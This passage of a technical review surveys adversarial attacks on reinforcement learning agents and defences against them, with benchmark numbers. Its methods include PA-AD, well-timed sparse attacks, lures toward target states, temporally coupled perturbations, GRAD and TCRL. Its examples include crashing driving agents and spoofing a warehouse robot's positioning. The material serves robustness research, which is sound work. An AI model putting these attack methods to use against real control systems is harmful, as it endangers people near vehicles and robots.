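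In Pong, the two attacks that only discourage the best action lowered the score from 21 to −10 and −14, while PA-AD lowered it to −21. The first two did about three quarters or more of the possible damage, as expected in a game where mistakes are punished almost immediately.

Planning matters most for judging agents that are supposed to be robust. Sun and colleagues attacked an Ant agent trained with the defence from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper. The agent scored 4,292 undisturbed and 4,662 under the attack that changes its action most, so it appeared immune to that attack. The attack on action values lowered its score to 3,412, the learned attack by Zhang and colleagues to 2,511, and PA-AD to −1,296. PA-AD had a much smaller effect on a HalfCheetah agent with the same defence, lowering its score from 3,632 to 2,512.

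Even PA-AD doesn't find the worst case. A Hopper agent trained to resist PA-AD scored 2,521 against it, but only 1,529 against the older learned attack. A learned attack shows that the victim's score can fall at least that low, but a stronger attack might lower it further.

### Looking ahead with a shared budget

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared a short-sighted attacker with one that looks ahead, without training either. Both alter the victim's actions directly. The short-sighted one chooses each change as though it were the last. The other works through the following cycle:

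1. It copies the environment and simulates the next *H* steps.
2. It calculates a harmful change to the action at each simulated step.
3. It shrinks these changes so that together they fit a total budget *B*.
4. It applies the first change, subtracts its size from the budget, and plans again over the steps that remain.

For a fair comparison, the short-sighted attacker got an equal share of the budget at each step (B/H). The main tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent must land a spacecraft gently, with ten episodes for each setting. With a budget of 3 over five steps, only the look-ahead attack lowered the score. With a budget of 5, both attacks worked, but looking ahead did much more damage. The advantage shrank at higher budgets, where both attacks did about as much harm as they could. In one episode the lander touched down, took off again and hovered until time ran out, wasting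 fuel. By then the attacker had stopped interfering with its sideways movement and was using its whole budget on vertical movement.

The look-ahead attacker had a second advantage besides planning, because it could save its budget for the steps where a change would do most harm, while the other attacker had to use the same amount at every step. The published pseudocode suggests that this second advantage explains most of the difference in results. The simulation in the pseudocode moves forward using the victim's intended actions, not the altered ones, so it doesn't show the attacker where its first change would leave the victim. The attacker therefore couldn't deliberately set up a second change, as the planner in the left-or-right example does. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they mainly show the value of using a budget unevenly.

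### Luring the victim to a chosen state

An attacker may want something more specific than a low score for the victim, such as making a car hit a particular obstacle. The attacker's MDP allows this because its reward doesn't have to be the negative of the victim's. McMahan and colleagues, for example, describe an attacker that earns a reward of 1 whenever the victim does what a chosen policy would do.

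*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced an attack of this kind, the enchanting attack, and described it as the first on a deep reinforcement learning agent to use planning. The attacker first plans as if it had complete control of the victim's actions. A video prediction model, trained on recordings of the game, predicts what the screen would look like after a given series of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 such series, keeps the 400 predicted to end closest to the target, samples new series similar to those, and repeats. It then perturbs the current image to make the victim take the first action of the best plan. The attacker plans again from the state the victim reaches, so one failed perturbation doesn't ruin the attack.

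In three of five Atari games, the attack brought victims to the target more than 70% of the time when the target was up to about 40 steps away. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicted badly. The attack was therefore limited by poor predictions rather than by an inability to control the victim. This is encouraging for defenders in unpredictable environments, though video prediction has presumably improved a great deal since 2017.

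Lin and colleagues produced each target by playing random actions from the starting point and recording where they led, without selecting for harm. This method guarantees that the target is reachable, but random play seldom ends up anywhere a skilled attacker would pick. The success rate shows that an attacker can steer a victim over dozens of steps, but it gives little indication of how much reward the victim would lose.

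### An attacker that remembers its perturbations

The attack by He and colleagues is a kind of test of the memoryless result. Their attacker, AAT, is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It takes in the recent states, the victim's actions and its own past perturbations over windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps, and produces the next perturbation in one pass.

By the argument above, the past perturbations that earlier attacks ignore shouldn't matter much. These attacks limit the size of each perturbation separately, with no total for the episode and no required link between steps. Knowing past perturbations can then help an ideal attacker only through the victim's memory. Atari victims usually have a short memory because they read the last four frames together. If the attacker can alter only the newest frame, the victim still sees the previous three perturbations, so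 it helps the attacker to know what they were. If the attacker can alter all four frames at every step, knowing them no longer helps.

The reported advantage of about 3% over earlier reward-based attacks fits this quite well. In Breakout with white-box access, AAT cut the scores of four victims from 356–427 to 6–8. Its lead over the best rival for each victim averages 2.8% of the undisturbed score. Against one victim, it did slightly worse than an attack called TSGE, leaving a score of 6.56 rather than 6.42. In Pong, He and colleagues also tested 12 victims with various defences. In four cases, AAT did less damage than an older attack that, by their account, ignores past perturbations.

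A small gain wouldn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about the best possible attacker and no attacker in these tests is known to be optimal. A transformer with a long input may learn a better attack from the same experience, or use past states to work out what is happening in the game.

AAT learns from recordings of earlier attacks, and its success also depended heavily on which recordings it learned from. When they came from attacks that had cut the victim's reward by more than 80%, AAT reduced one Seaquest victim's score from 2,385 to 360, compared with 2,326 when they came from random perturbations. AAT's input included past perturbations in both cases, so including them had almost no effect on its own.

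Comparisons between attacks are also too unstable for a 3% difference to be reliable. In He and colleagues' white-box Breakout tests, PA-AD did less damage than the simple gradient attack against all four victims. In Sun and colleagues' tests, it beat the simple attack every time, including on Breakout. The two groups used different victims and measured perturbation size differently, and each had reason to tune its own attack most carefully. He and colleagues averaged over 10 runs, while Sun and colleagues averaged their Atari results over 1,000 episodes. Two other recent whole-trajectory attacks, MBRL-Attack and CAAD, are missing from the comparison because their code wasn't publicly available.

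He and colleagues tested parts of their design separately by replacing the three-window attention with ordinary attention, changing the number of windows and swapping the signal that guides training. Going from one window to three made the attack stronger, which suggests that a longer history is useful, but the windows contain past states and actions as well as perturbations. A cleaner test of whether past perturbations help would be to train the same transformer twice on the same recordings, once with those perturbations blanked out, and try both versions on a victim that sees only the current state. If the version that saw past perturbations still did better, the cause would have to be how the attacker learns, because an ideal attacker would gain nothing from the extra input.

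## How much does the moment of attack matter?

In Pong, a false image does no harm while the ball is on the far side of the screen, but it can make the agent lose the point if it arrives as the ball nears the paddle. Lin and colleagues used this example in 2017 to argue that an attacker shouldn't disturb every step. Their strategically timed attack disturbs only the steps where a wrong action seems likely to do the most harm.

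Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to find a limited number of critical states, where replacing the victim's action with a random one does the most damage. To measure how much timing matters, they made the same replacement in an equal number of randomly chosen states. Across three contests between simulated robots and three motorway driving tasks, replacements in random states raised the victim's failure rate by 3 to 6 percentage points, while those in critical states raised it by 23 to 35. In a sumo contest, for example, the victim failed 65% of the time undisturbed, 68% with replacements in random states and 88% with replacements in critical states.

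### Choosing steps under a cap

Lin and colleagues state the attacker's problem as follows. An episode has *L* steps. For each step *t*, the attacker chooses a perturbation δₜ and a switch *bₜ*, which is 1 if it uses the perturbation and 0 if it leaves the step alone. It wants to minimise the victim's return, subject to

Σ bₜ ≤ Γ,

where Γ is much smaller than *L*. This cap is an episode budget, unlike the per-step budget ε.

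Each step is either attacked or not, so an episode of L steps has 2ᴸ possible schedules, or about a billion for 30 steps and a billion billion for 60. Attacking at most 3 of 30 steps leaves only 4,526 schedules, but there are about 2 × 10²³ ways to choose 25 steps out of 100. A fixed schedule may also be useless if the game involves chance, since the attacker doesn't know in advance when the ball will reach the paddle. Lin and colleagues considered the problem too hard to solve directly and used a heuristic.

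In a small environment, however, there is no need to search through schedules. If the victim is memoryless, adding the number of attacks left, *k*, to the state gives the attacker an ordinary MDP again, as with the remaining storms in the example of the two bridges. Let W(s, k) be the victim's expected return from state *s* when the attacker has *k* attacks left and uses them as well as possible. Then W(s, 0) = V(s), and for larger *k*

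W(s, k) = min { Σₐ π(a | s) Qₖ(s, a), min Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Qₖ₋₁(s, a) },

where

Qₖ(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) [r + γW(s′, k)].

The expression before the comma is the victim's return if the attacker waits. The expression after it is the return if the attacker shows the victim the most harmful permitted false state *ŝ* and has one fewer attack left. If the episode has a fixed length, the state must also include the step number. The calculation needs Γ + 1 copies of each state, so 1,000 states become 11,000 with a cap of Γ = 10 attacks.

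In *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) solved a version of this problem with two attackers and two victims moving around a circle of three locations. Each attacker had a budget of 10 units over five steps, and each attack used between 1 and 3 units, depending on who attacked whom. The best plan left the victims with about 51% of their normal reward, while attacking at random left them with about 84%.

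The recursion also shows that the attacker should wait if it expects a better opportunity, because an attack used now isn't available later. It also shows that the attacker should become less selective as the episode runs out, because an attack left unused at the end has no value.

### Rules for picking the moment

The recursion is impractical when the states are images, so researchers have mostly used simpler rules. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Jernej Kos and Dawn Song perturbed a Pong agent's frames only when its value estimate was above 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to earning a reward. This attack perturbed about 120 frames per episode. Perturbing every tenth frame affected about 125 but did much less damage. They also computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it for the frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new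 one for every frame, so an attacker that can alter every frame can avoid most of the computation without choosing when to attack.

A high value doesn't necessarily mean the next action matters, though. In the corridor from the start of this report, Room 4 has the highest value, but the agent has a choice only in Room 1, which has the lowest.

Lin and colleagues' rule would pick Room 1. It uses the gap between the probabilities of the victim's most and least preferred actions,

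c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s),

and the attacker strikes when the gap reaches a threshold β, pushing the victim towards its least preferred action. On average over five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps in this way lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

This gap measures how strongly the victim prefers some actions to others, which can differ from how much is at stake. For victims that learn action values, Lin and colleagues convert the values into probabilities with a softmax function, which gives higher-valued actions a larger share. With two actions and their softmax settings, the gap is almost exactly 1 whether the values differ by 10 or by 100, so the rule treats a bad mistake and a disastrous one the same. The threshold also stays the same however many attacks or steps remain in the episode.

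Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, used a related measure, the entropy of the victim's action probabilities, which is high when the victim is undecided. They needed to disturb only about 1% of frames to defeat one Breakout agent. But not all of these rules choose the same moments. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some attackers act when the victim strongly prefers one action, while others, trying to stay hidden, act only when its action values are close together. Li, Pan and Cambria instead trained an attacker to choose between attacking and waiting, rewarding it for changing the victim's action, attacking rarely and lowering the victim's total reward.

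Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a different team from the one behind PA-AD, proposed two ways to account for what happens after the attacked step. In their Critical Point Attack, the attacker learns a model of the environment and uses it at each step as follows:

1. It predicts where the victim will be *M* steps later if left alone.
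2. It simulates different series of *N* consecutive wrong actions and predicts where each would leave the victim.
3. It measures the difference using a hand-written indicator of danger, such as a car's distance from the centre of the road.
4. If the difference for some series exceeds a threshold, it carries out that series. Otherwise it waits and repeats the process at the next step.

Their Antagonist Attack needs no model or danger indicator. It uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking agent to choose when to strike and which action to induce, and the agent's reward is the negative of the victim's. The table shows how many steps Sun and colleagues had to attack to defeat the victim or greatly reduce its reward.

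| Task | Lin and colleagues' rule | Critical Point | Antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS (car racing) | about 80 | 1 | – |
| Inverted Pendulum | – | – | 2 |
| Hopper | – | – | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | – | – | 5 |
| Walker2d | – | – | 3 |

The last four are MuJoCo tasks, where a step lasts about 4 milliseconds, so even five steps take only 20 milliseconds.

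In TORCS, the Critical Point attacker tried 200 steering angles at each step and predicted the car's position three steps later, because a steering error usually takes a few steps to show its effect. It attacked mostly near corners, where the car was unstable. Lin and colleagues' rule often chose straight stretches, where the victim had strong preferences because it was earning a lot of reward, but a mistake did little harm.

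However, the difference between 1 and 80 steps is partly due to how the attacks were tested. Lin and colleagues' rule needs a fixed list of actions, so Sun and colleagues trained a separate victim for it with a different algorithm. The Atari figures also cover only one ball or life. At two steps per ball, an attacker would need 42 attacked steps to make the victim lose a Pong match 21–0. Counted per point, Kos and Song's 120 frames come to about six, the same as for Lin and colleagues' rule.

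### Why the best steps can be a bad combination

All the rules based on the victim's current values or preferences judge each step separately. This can fail badly when attacks reinforce each other. Suppose an attacker can disturb only two of the four steps in a walking robot's episode. Attacking step 1 or step 4 alone lowers the robot's score by 3 points, and attacking step 2 or step 3 alone lowers it by 1. Attacking steps 2 and 3 together topples the robot and lowers its score by 10. An attacker who ranks the steps individually picks 1 and 4, which lowers the score by only 6. Recalculating after the first choice doesn't help, because once the attacker has chosen step 1, adding step 4 still lowers the score by another 3 points, while adding step 2 or step 3 lowers it by only 1.

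The recursion finds the right pair if the state includes whether the robot is off balance. After an attack on step 2, a second attack on step 3 does another 9 points of damage, so an attacker who reaches step 2 with both attacks left can do 10 points in total. Attacking at step 1 would do 3 points of damage immediately but allow only 3 more later, so the attacker waits.

Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found cases where attacks at scattered key moments did too little damage to the performance of simulated MuJoCo robots. Their attack, SequΛ, disturbs the victim only during one short run of consecutive steps. It severely reduced the robots' performance and was as effective as attacks that could choose scattered steps. They also consider it more realistic, because an attacker may have only brief access to a system and can't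 always return at the next ideal moment.

Control theory has a similar result for an attacker who jams the signal to a machine, which then keeps following its last command. Suppose each jammed step increases the machine's deviation from balance by a quarter, and each free step reduces it by a fifth. Four jammed steps in a row multiply the deviation by about 2.4. If the attacker jams every other step instead, the controller undoes each increase on the next step. Earlier studies proved that consecutive jamming is best for the attacker under certain conditions. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to controllers that choose when to send their next command, although its proof concerns an upper limit on the deviation, not the deviation itself.

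Haroon and colleagues also tested a short-sighted attacker that jams only if it predicts that deviation will increase at the next step. Against one controller for a simulated quadrotor, it failed to cause a crash in 42% of episodes, while a trained attacker caused one every time. When the machine is close to balance, some of the jams needed to crash it do no immediate damage, so the short-sighted attacker rejects them. On a pendulum and a cart balancing a pole, the trained attacker facing the same type of controller didn't wait for a special moment. It jammed continuously from the first step, so keeping the attacks together was what mattered there.

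An attacker should group its attacks when the victim would otherwise recover between them, and spread them out when each one can cause a separate loss. In Pong, for example, two disturbed steps may be enough to make the victim miss a ball, and any further attacks on the same ball are wasted.

### Learning to time attacks on a driving agent

In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker for Lin and colleagues' capped problem. Its input included the number of attacks left, as the recursion requires. The Antagonist Attack also had a cap, but its attacker received only the environment's state, so it couldn't become more selective as its attacks ran out.

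The victims had to turn left across traffic at a junction without signals, in episodes of up to 30 steps. They earned reward for speed, so an attacker trained to lower their reward might have just slowed them down. Fan and colleagues therefore rewarded the attacker only for collisions. The table compares this attacker with one that disturbed every step, over 100 test episodes. Both attackers used the fast gradient sign method. The victims differ in their training algorithm.

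| Victim | Collisions, no attack | Collisions, every step | Attacks used | Collisions, timed | Attacks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 98% | 17.4 | 96% | 2.5 |
| SAC | 0% | 94% | 20.1 | 88% | 2.7 |
| TD3 | 20% | 100% | 17.4 | 94% | 2.0 |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 100% | 16.7 | 94% | 2.8 |

Timing the attacks reduced their number by a factor of six to nine, but also led to slightly fewer collisions. The attacker used around three attacks per episode whether the cap was 5 or 10.

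Fan and colleagues also report that timing improved "attack efficiency" by at least 130% on average. They calculate efficiency by multiplying the collision rate by e^(−0.05 × number of attacks), and the improvement depends heavily on this formula. For the PPO victim in the table, the improvement is about 106%, but it would be only 14% if the coefficient were 0.01 instead of 0.05, so the collision rates and attack counts are more informative.

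### Is the choice of moment neglected?

Researchers do not seem to have neglected this use of time. Kos and Song called time an "important dimension" of attacks on agents in 2017, the same year that Huang and colleagues published their attack on every frame. Work on the problem has continued, and *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) uses a version of Lin and colleagues' capped problem for driving agents. Yet *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduces a selective attack, still criticizes existing white-box attacks for disturbing all states uniformly, although Lin and colleagues had already attacked selectively eight years earlier.

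Leaving timing out of a test also matters less than it might seem, because an attacker who may disturb every step can choose to leave some alone. With the same per-step budget, the best unlimited attack therefore does at least as much damage as the best timed one, and an agent that withstands the unlimited attack will also withstand the timed one. Timing matters when each intervention has a drawback for the attacker, such as using up energy or access, or risking discovery.

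The risk of discovery is the least tested of these. Lin et al., Sun et al. and Fan et al. all give stealth as a reason for attacking fewer steps, but none of their experiments includes a detector. A detector that checks each image separately has fewer chances to catch three disturbed steps than twenty, but one that looks for sudden changes between images might catch isolated disturbances more easily than continuous ones.

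Routine tests may also time their sparse attacks poorly. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, includes a test that disturbs every *n*th frame. Kos and Song had already found that attacks at regular intervals were much weaker than the same number of well-timed ones. In Haroon and colleagues' tests on a pendulum controller, the trained attacker defeated the controller every time, but jamming at regular intervals failed to topple the pendulum in 97% of episodes. An agent could therefore pass a test with regular attacks and still be easy to defeat with the same number of attacks at better moments.

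## What changes when disturbances must be consistent from one step to the next?

A per-step budget would let the wind reverse completely from one step to the next. To rule this out, Liang and colleagues added a second limit, on how much a perturbation can change. If pₜ is the perturbation at step *t*, the attacker has to satisfy both

‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄.

The first condition is the usual per-step budget, ε. The second limits the difference between successive perturbations to at most ε̄. An attack that meets both conditions is temporally coupled. With ε = 1 and ε̄ = 0.2, an attacker pushing at −1 needs ten steps to reach +1.

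If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the second limit has no effect, because two perturbations of size ε or less can't be more than 2ε apart. If ε̄ is 0, the attacker must keep the same perturbation for the whole episode. *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (2022) studied something close to this, scaling the torque of each joint by a fixed factor, as a damaged motor might. A constant disturbance can still do harm. When Liang and colleagues permanently changed the range of an actuator in HalfCheetah's back, even their own robust agent's score fell from 6,047 to 1,369.

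How realistic the second limit is depends on what the attacker controls. Wind can't reverse instantly, but someone who has hacked a sensor can send any reading at any step. Such an attacker would need another reason to keep the perturbations consistent, such as avoiding a detector that looks for sudden jumps. Liang and colleagues tested coupled attacks on observations and on actions, and the wind example supports the tests on actions much better than those on observations.

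### Training as a game between two populations

Liang and colleagues' defence, GRAD (Game-theoretic Response approach for Adversarial Defense), treats training as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the agent loses. An older method, ATLA, trains an agent and an attacker in turn, which can make them cycle through the same strategies. For example, if the attacker learns to push from the left, the agent learns to lean left. When the attacker switches to pushing from the right, the agent learns to lean right and forgets how to handle pushes from the left.

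GRAD keeps the earlier versions of both sides:

1. It starts with a small population of agents and another of attackers, and measures the agent's average return for every pairing.
2. It finds an equilibrium, which is a mix of agents and a mix of attackers such that neither side could do better by changing its own mix.
3. It trains a new agent against attackers drawn from the attackers' mix, and a new attacker against agents drawn from the agents' mix.
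4. It adds both to their populations, measures the new pairings, and repeats until the newcomers bring almost no improvement.

In the wind example, suppose the agent loses nothing if it leans into the wind and 10 if it leans the other way. With one agent and one attacker for each direction, both sides mix equally at equilibrium, and the agent loses 5 on average. A new agent that first senses the wind and then leans into it might lose only 2 against either attacker, so it does better against the mix than either existing agent. Coupling makes this strategy more useful, because a wind that can't reverse quickly is predictable for the next few steps.

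Liang and colleagues prove that this process ends close to an equilibrium of the full game, but the proof assumes a limited set of actions and nearly optimal training in every round. In the worst case, the populations would have to grow until they contained every possible policy. The proof doesn't cover the simulated robots in the paper's tests, because they choose from a continuous range of actions.

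### How well GRAD worked

The tests used the five MuJoCo robots and the usual values of ε, with ε̄ set to about a fifth of ε. Liang and colleagues trained ten agents with different random seeds and reported the median. To attack observations, they used a coupled version of PA-AD, the planning attack from Sun and colleagues. They compared GRAD with other defences, including agents trained by the alternating method, some against ordinary PA-AD and others against coupled PA-AD. Another was WocaR, a defence from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) that estimates the worst case instead of training an attacker.

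Under coupled attacks on observations, GRAD scored an average of 45% higher than the strongest rival. For attacks on actions, the clearest example was Humanoid, where GRAD led by 17% under ordinary attacks and 40% under coupled ones. When coupled attacks could alter both observations and actions, GRAD led by at least 10% on every robot.

Liang and colleagues also tried a slower attack, in which each perturbation had to stay close to the average of the previous ten. With ε = 1 and ε̄ = 0.2, reversing the wind would take about 50 steps instead of ten. GRAD again scored highest on all five robots, beating the better of two rivals by margins from 5% on HalfCheetah to 36% on Humanoid.

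Some of GRAD's lead may come from longer training. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three easier robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the agents trained by the alternating method had 2 million or 10 million, depending on task difficulty. Even the comparison with the agent trained against coupled attacks doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the amount of training also differed.

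These percentages compare defences, so they don't measure how much stronger a coupled attack is than an ordinary one. Liang and colleagues provide better evidence on that in a test that varied ε̄ while attacking the same kinds of agent. The attack on WocaR worked well at ε̄ = 0.02. Close to zero, the limit left the attacker too little freedom, and above 0.02 the attack weakened as the limit loosened. GRAD's score stayed roughly the same throughout.

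### Why a stricter limit can't help an ideal attacker

It is odd that an attack should weaken when the attacker gets more freedom. Every coupled attack stays within ε, so it is also an ordinary attack, and an attacker with only a per-step budget could copy it exactly. Let W(ε̄) be the victim's return under the best attack that satisfies both limits. For a given victim and a given ε,

W(2ε) ≤ W(ε̄) for every ε̄,

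because raising ε̄ only adds options. If a victim's measured return goes up as ε̄ rises, and chance isn't responsible, the attackers with more freedom must have missed attacks that were open to them.

The same argument applies to agents that researchers have already certified as robust by testing. A coupled attack stays within the usual budget. If it lowers an agent's score below its score under ordinary attack, the ordinary attack wasn't the strongest available within that budget, and the test overstated the agent's robustness.

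Liang and colleagues used PA-AD for ordinary attacks on observations because they considered it the strongest, although the older learned attack by Zhang and colleagues can do more damage on Hopper. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) tested both attacks on the same types of agent. The table shows those scores beside those Liang and colleagues report for their slower coupled attack. "PA-ATLA" is the agent trained in alternation with ordinary PA-AD.

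| Robot and agent | Zhang and colleagues' attack | Ordinary PA-AD | Slower coupled attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PA-ATLA | 1,529 | 2,521 | 2,334 |
| Hopper, WocaR | 2,390 | 2,579 | 2,256 |
| Walker, PA-ATLA | 3,450 | 2,248 | 2,137 |
| Walker, WocaR | 3,770 | 2,722 | 2,619 |
| HalfCheetah, PA-ATLA | 4,872 | 3,840 | 3,669 |
| HalfCheetah, WocaR | 5,365 | 4,269 | 4,228 |
| Ant, WocaR | 3,822 | 3,164 | 3,229 |

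The slower coupled attack did the most damage in five of the seven rows, but its scores were only 1% to 6% below those under the more damaging ordinary attack, and each gap is smaller than the standard deviation of the scores. In the first row, an ordinary attack did far more damage than the coupled one. The two papers may have trained their agents separately, so small differences mean little. A tester who ran both ordinary attacks on these agents would have missed little of the damage that the slower coupled attack can do. The main coupled attack can change direction faster and may have a larger advantage.

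### Why a restricted attacker might learn more

Liang and colleagues' explanation is that a smaller space is easier to search. If the limits apply to each input number separately, setting ε̄ to a fifth of ε leaves the attacker at most a fifth of the usual range for each number at each step. Hopper has 11 input numbers, so the volume of possible choices at each step shrinks to about one 49-millionth of the original. The actual reduction in PA-AD's search is probably much smaller, because its director doesn't search over the input numbers.

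A smaller space helps an attacker only if it still contains strong attacks. For walking robots it probably does, since a steady push to one side can topple a robot while alternating pushes partly cancel out. In the tests on Humanoid, the WocaR agent tended to fall to one side under coupled attacks. But an ordinary attacker can push steadily too, so it must also have trouble learning to do so.

That trouble could come from how attackers explore. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning tries random variations and keeps those that work. If it pushes the robot 100 times with equal force, each time randomly to the left or right, and the robot doesn't correct for the pushes, the robot typically ends up only about 10 pushes' worth from where it started. A hundred pushes in the same direction would move it ten times as far, but random exploration almost never produces them. A coupled attacker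 can't reverse suddenly, so even its random variations include sustained pushes.

Work on ordinary agents makes this plausible. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) reports that PPO, the algorithm behind GRAD's agents, explores and performs better when the random part of an agent's actions is correlated over time. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises results for two families of algorithms, and in both an intermediate amount of correlation worked best. Similarly, attacks were strongest at an intermediate value of ε̄, although both papers studied agents learning a task, not attackers.

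A few experiments could settle the matter:

- Take a trained coupled attacker, remove the second limit and continue training. The attacker starts with everything it has learned, so if it then becomes stronger, the limit was useful only as a training aid.
- Train an ordinary attacker with correlated exploration but no second limit. If it does as much damage as the coupled attacker, exploration explains the difference.
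- Give both attackers more and more training. If the ordinary attacker's problem is a larger search, it should eventually catch up.
- Calculate the best attack of each kind in a small grid world. This would show how much damage an ideal attacker gives up by accepting the second limit, which no comparison of trained attackers can reveal.

Until then, the safest robustness figure to report for a per-step budget is the agent's lowest score under any attack within that budget, coupled or not.

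### Overcautious agents

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar limit to the physics of a robot. The attacker controls three physical parameters, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and can change them by at most 0.001 per step. Moving a parameter across its full range therefore takes at least 1,000 steps, so the disturbance resembles a part gradually wearing out more than a sudden gust of wind.

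Coupling breaks the rectangularity that makes worst cases easy to compute, but here the attacker's relevant history is only three numbers. Zouitine and colleagues add the current parameters ψ to the state, which gives

V(s, ψ) = maxₐ min Σ p(s′) [r + γV(s′, ψ + b)],

where the minimum is over the permitted changes *b*, and the probabilities *p* depend on the new parameters ψ + b. They prove that repeated use of this equation converges to the right values, provided that the agent can see ψ. In practice it often can't, so they also trained agents that see only the robot's state, and others that see the previous state and action as well, from which they might infer ψ.

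Scores are scaled so that an agent without robust training gets 0 and an agent trained by M2TD3, a robust method that lets the parameters jump at every step, gets 1. When the attacker could change the parameters only slowly, agents trained by a version of M2TD3 with the same limit averaged 2.9 without seeing the parameters and 3.07 when they could see them. Agents trained on randomly chosen parameters, with no attacker, scored 1.47. Standard M2TD3 therefore did worse than random training, which supports the view that agents trained against sudden jumps become too cautious. When Zouitine and colleagues instead fixed the parameters at their worst values for the whole episode, the agents trained with the limit and without seeing the parameters scored 1.02, almost the same as standard M2TD3.

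The attacker's damage levelled off on all five robots within 5 million training steps, which makes it less likely that the attacker was undertrained.

Overcaution could also explain part of GRAD's lead. An agent prepared for impossible gusts may give up speed for stability it doesn't need, and so score lower than GRAD in realistic wind. But by the argument above, overcaution can't explain why an agent would score lower under coupled attacks than under ordinary ones.

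### Adding safety limits

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) brought coupled attacks to constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to earn reward while keeping a cost, such as how often a robot enters a hazardous area, below a threshold. In one example, an attacker hijacks a warehouse's positioning signals and shifts a robot's apparent location a little further in the same direction at each step, until the robot drives into hazardous materials.

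Their second limit changes during the episode:

ε̄ₜ = ε̄ₜ₋₁ + α‖pₜ₋₁‖, with α between 0 and 1.

The limit is meant to let attacks intensify over time, but it can only grow, and it grows fastest when the attacker pushes hardest. With ε = 1, a starting limit of 0.2 and α = 0.1, an attacker pushing at full strength would raise it to 2 after 18 steps, and from then on the attack would be an ordinary one.

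TCRL's defence has two parts. The first is a network that estimates the highest future cost an attacker could cause:

Q(s, a) = c + γ max Q(s′, a′),

averaged over the possible next states. Here *c* is the immediate cost, and the maximum is over every action that a false observation within ε could induce. The calculation ignores ε̄ altogether, so it allows for coupled attacks only because it allows for all ordinary ones.

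The second part puts two constraints on the agent's rewards during training. Rewards close together in time mustn't be too strongly correlated, and their distribution mustn't change too abruptly. Xu and colleagues want to stop an attacker from using past rewards to predict later ones. But the coupled attacker in their tests uses estimates of the victim's future reward and cost to choose perturbations, not its past rewards, so the tests don't show whether the constraints work for the intended reason.

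Xu and colleagues tested TCRL on a simulated ball and a simulated car, each with two tasks. They compared it with an agent with no robust training, one trained with random noise, and one trained against an ordinary attack that maximises cost. They did not include GRAD in the comparison. Zouitine and colleagues didn't compare their results with GRAD's numerically either, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication of GRAD. The table gives TCRL's results and the lowest cost among the other agents under the coupled attack.

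| Task | Best rival's cost, coupled attack | TCRL's cost, coupled attack | TCRL's cost, ordinary cost attack | TCRL's reward, no attack | TCRL's reward, coupled attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 25.32 | 3.84 | 15.56 | 669 | 709 |
| Ball-Run | 29.32 | 1.56 | 6.62 | 1,032 | 1,155 |
| Car-Circle | 2.72 | 2.38 | 7.58 | 161 | 177 |
| Car-Run | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 760 | 900 |

TCRL had the lowest cost under the coupled attack in all four tasks, by a wide margin in the ball tasks and a narrow one in the car tasks. Xu and colleagues report that it reduces cost "by up to 190.77 times", but this figure comes from a comparison with one of the weaker rivals on Car-Run. The rival's cost was 34.52 and TCRL's was 0.18, and the figure is the difference divided by TCRL's cost. The best rival on that task had a cost of 0.36, and the gap between it and TCRL is smaller than the spread of the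 results.

The coupled attack also seems to have been a poor test of TCRL. In every task, the ordinary attack caused three to four times as much cost as the coupled one. The coupled attacker was also supposed to lower the reward, yet TCRL earned more reward under this attack than without one. Xu and colleagues credit TCRL's cautious strategy, but a weak attacker is a simpler explanation. The attacker tries to minimise the reward minus a fraction of the cost, and in all four tasks it would have done better by that measure if it had left the observations unchanged, which both limits allow. It is also myopic, since it relies on the victim's value estimates.

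The coupled attack did more damage than the ordinary cost attack to the agent that had trained against the ordinary one. Its cost rose from 8.58 under the ordinary attack to 25.32 under the coupled attack in Ball-Circle, and from 4.58 to 29.32 in Ball-Run. Both attacks had the same per-step budget, so the ordinary attack was far from the worst case. However, the two attacks also had different objectives, and the increase could come entirely from that difference.

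## What happens when rewards, observations or actions arrive late?

The usual limit ε on the size of a perturbation describes delay attacks poorly. A camera image from one second ago may differ from the current image in almost every pixel, by far more than any normal ε, even though it is a genuine image. An agent that withstands every perturbation within ε could therefore still fail when its signals are late.

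### Late rewards in training

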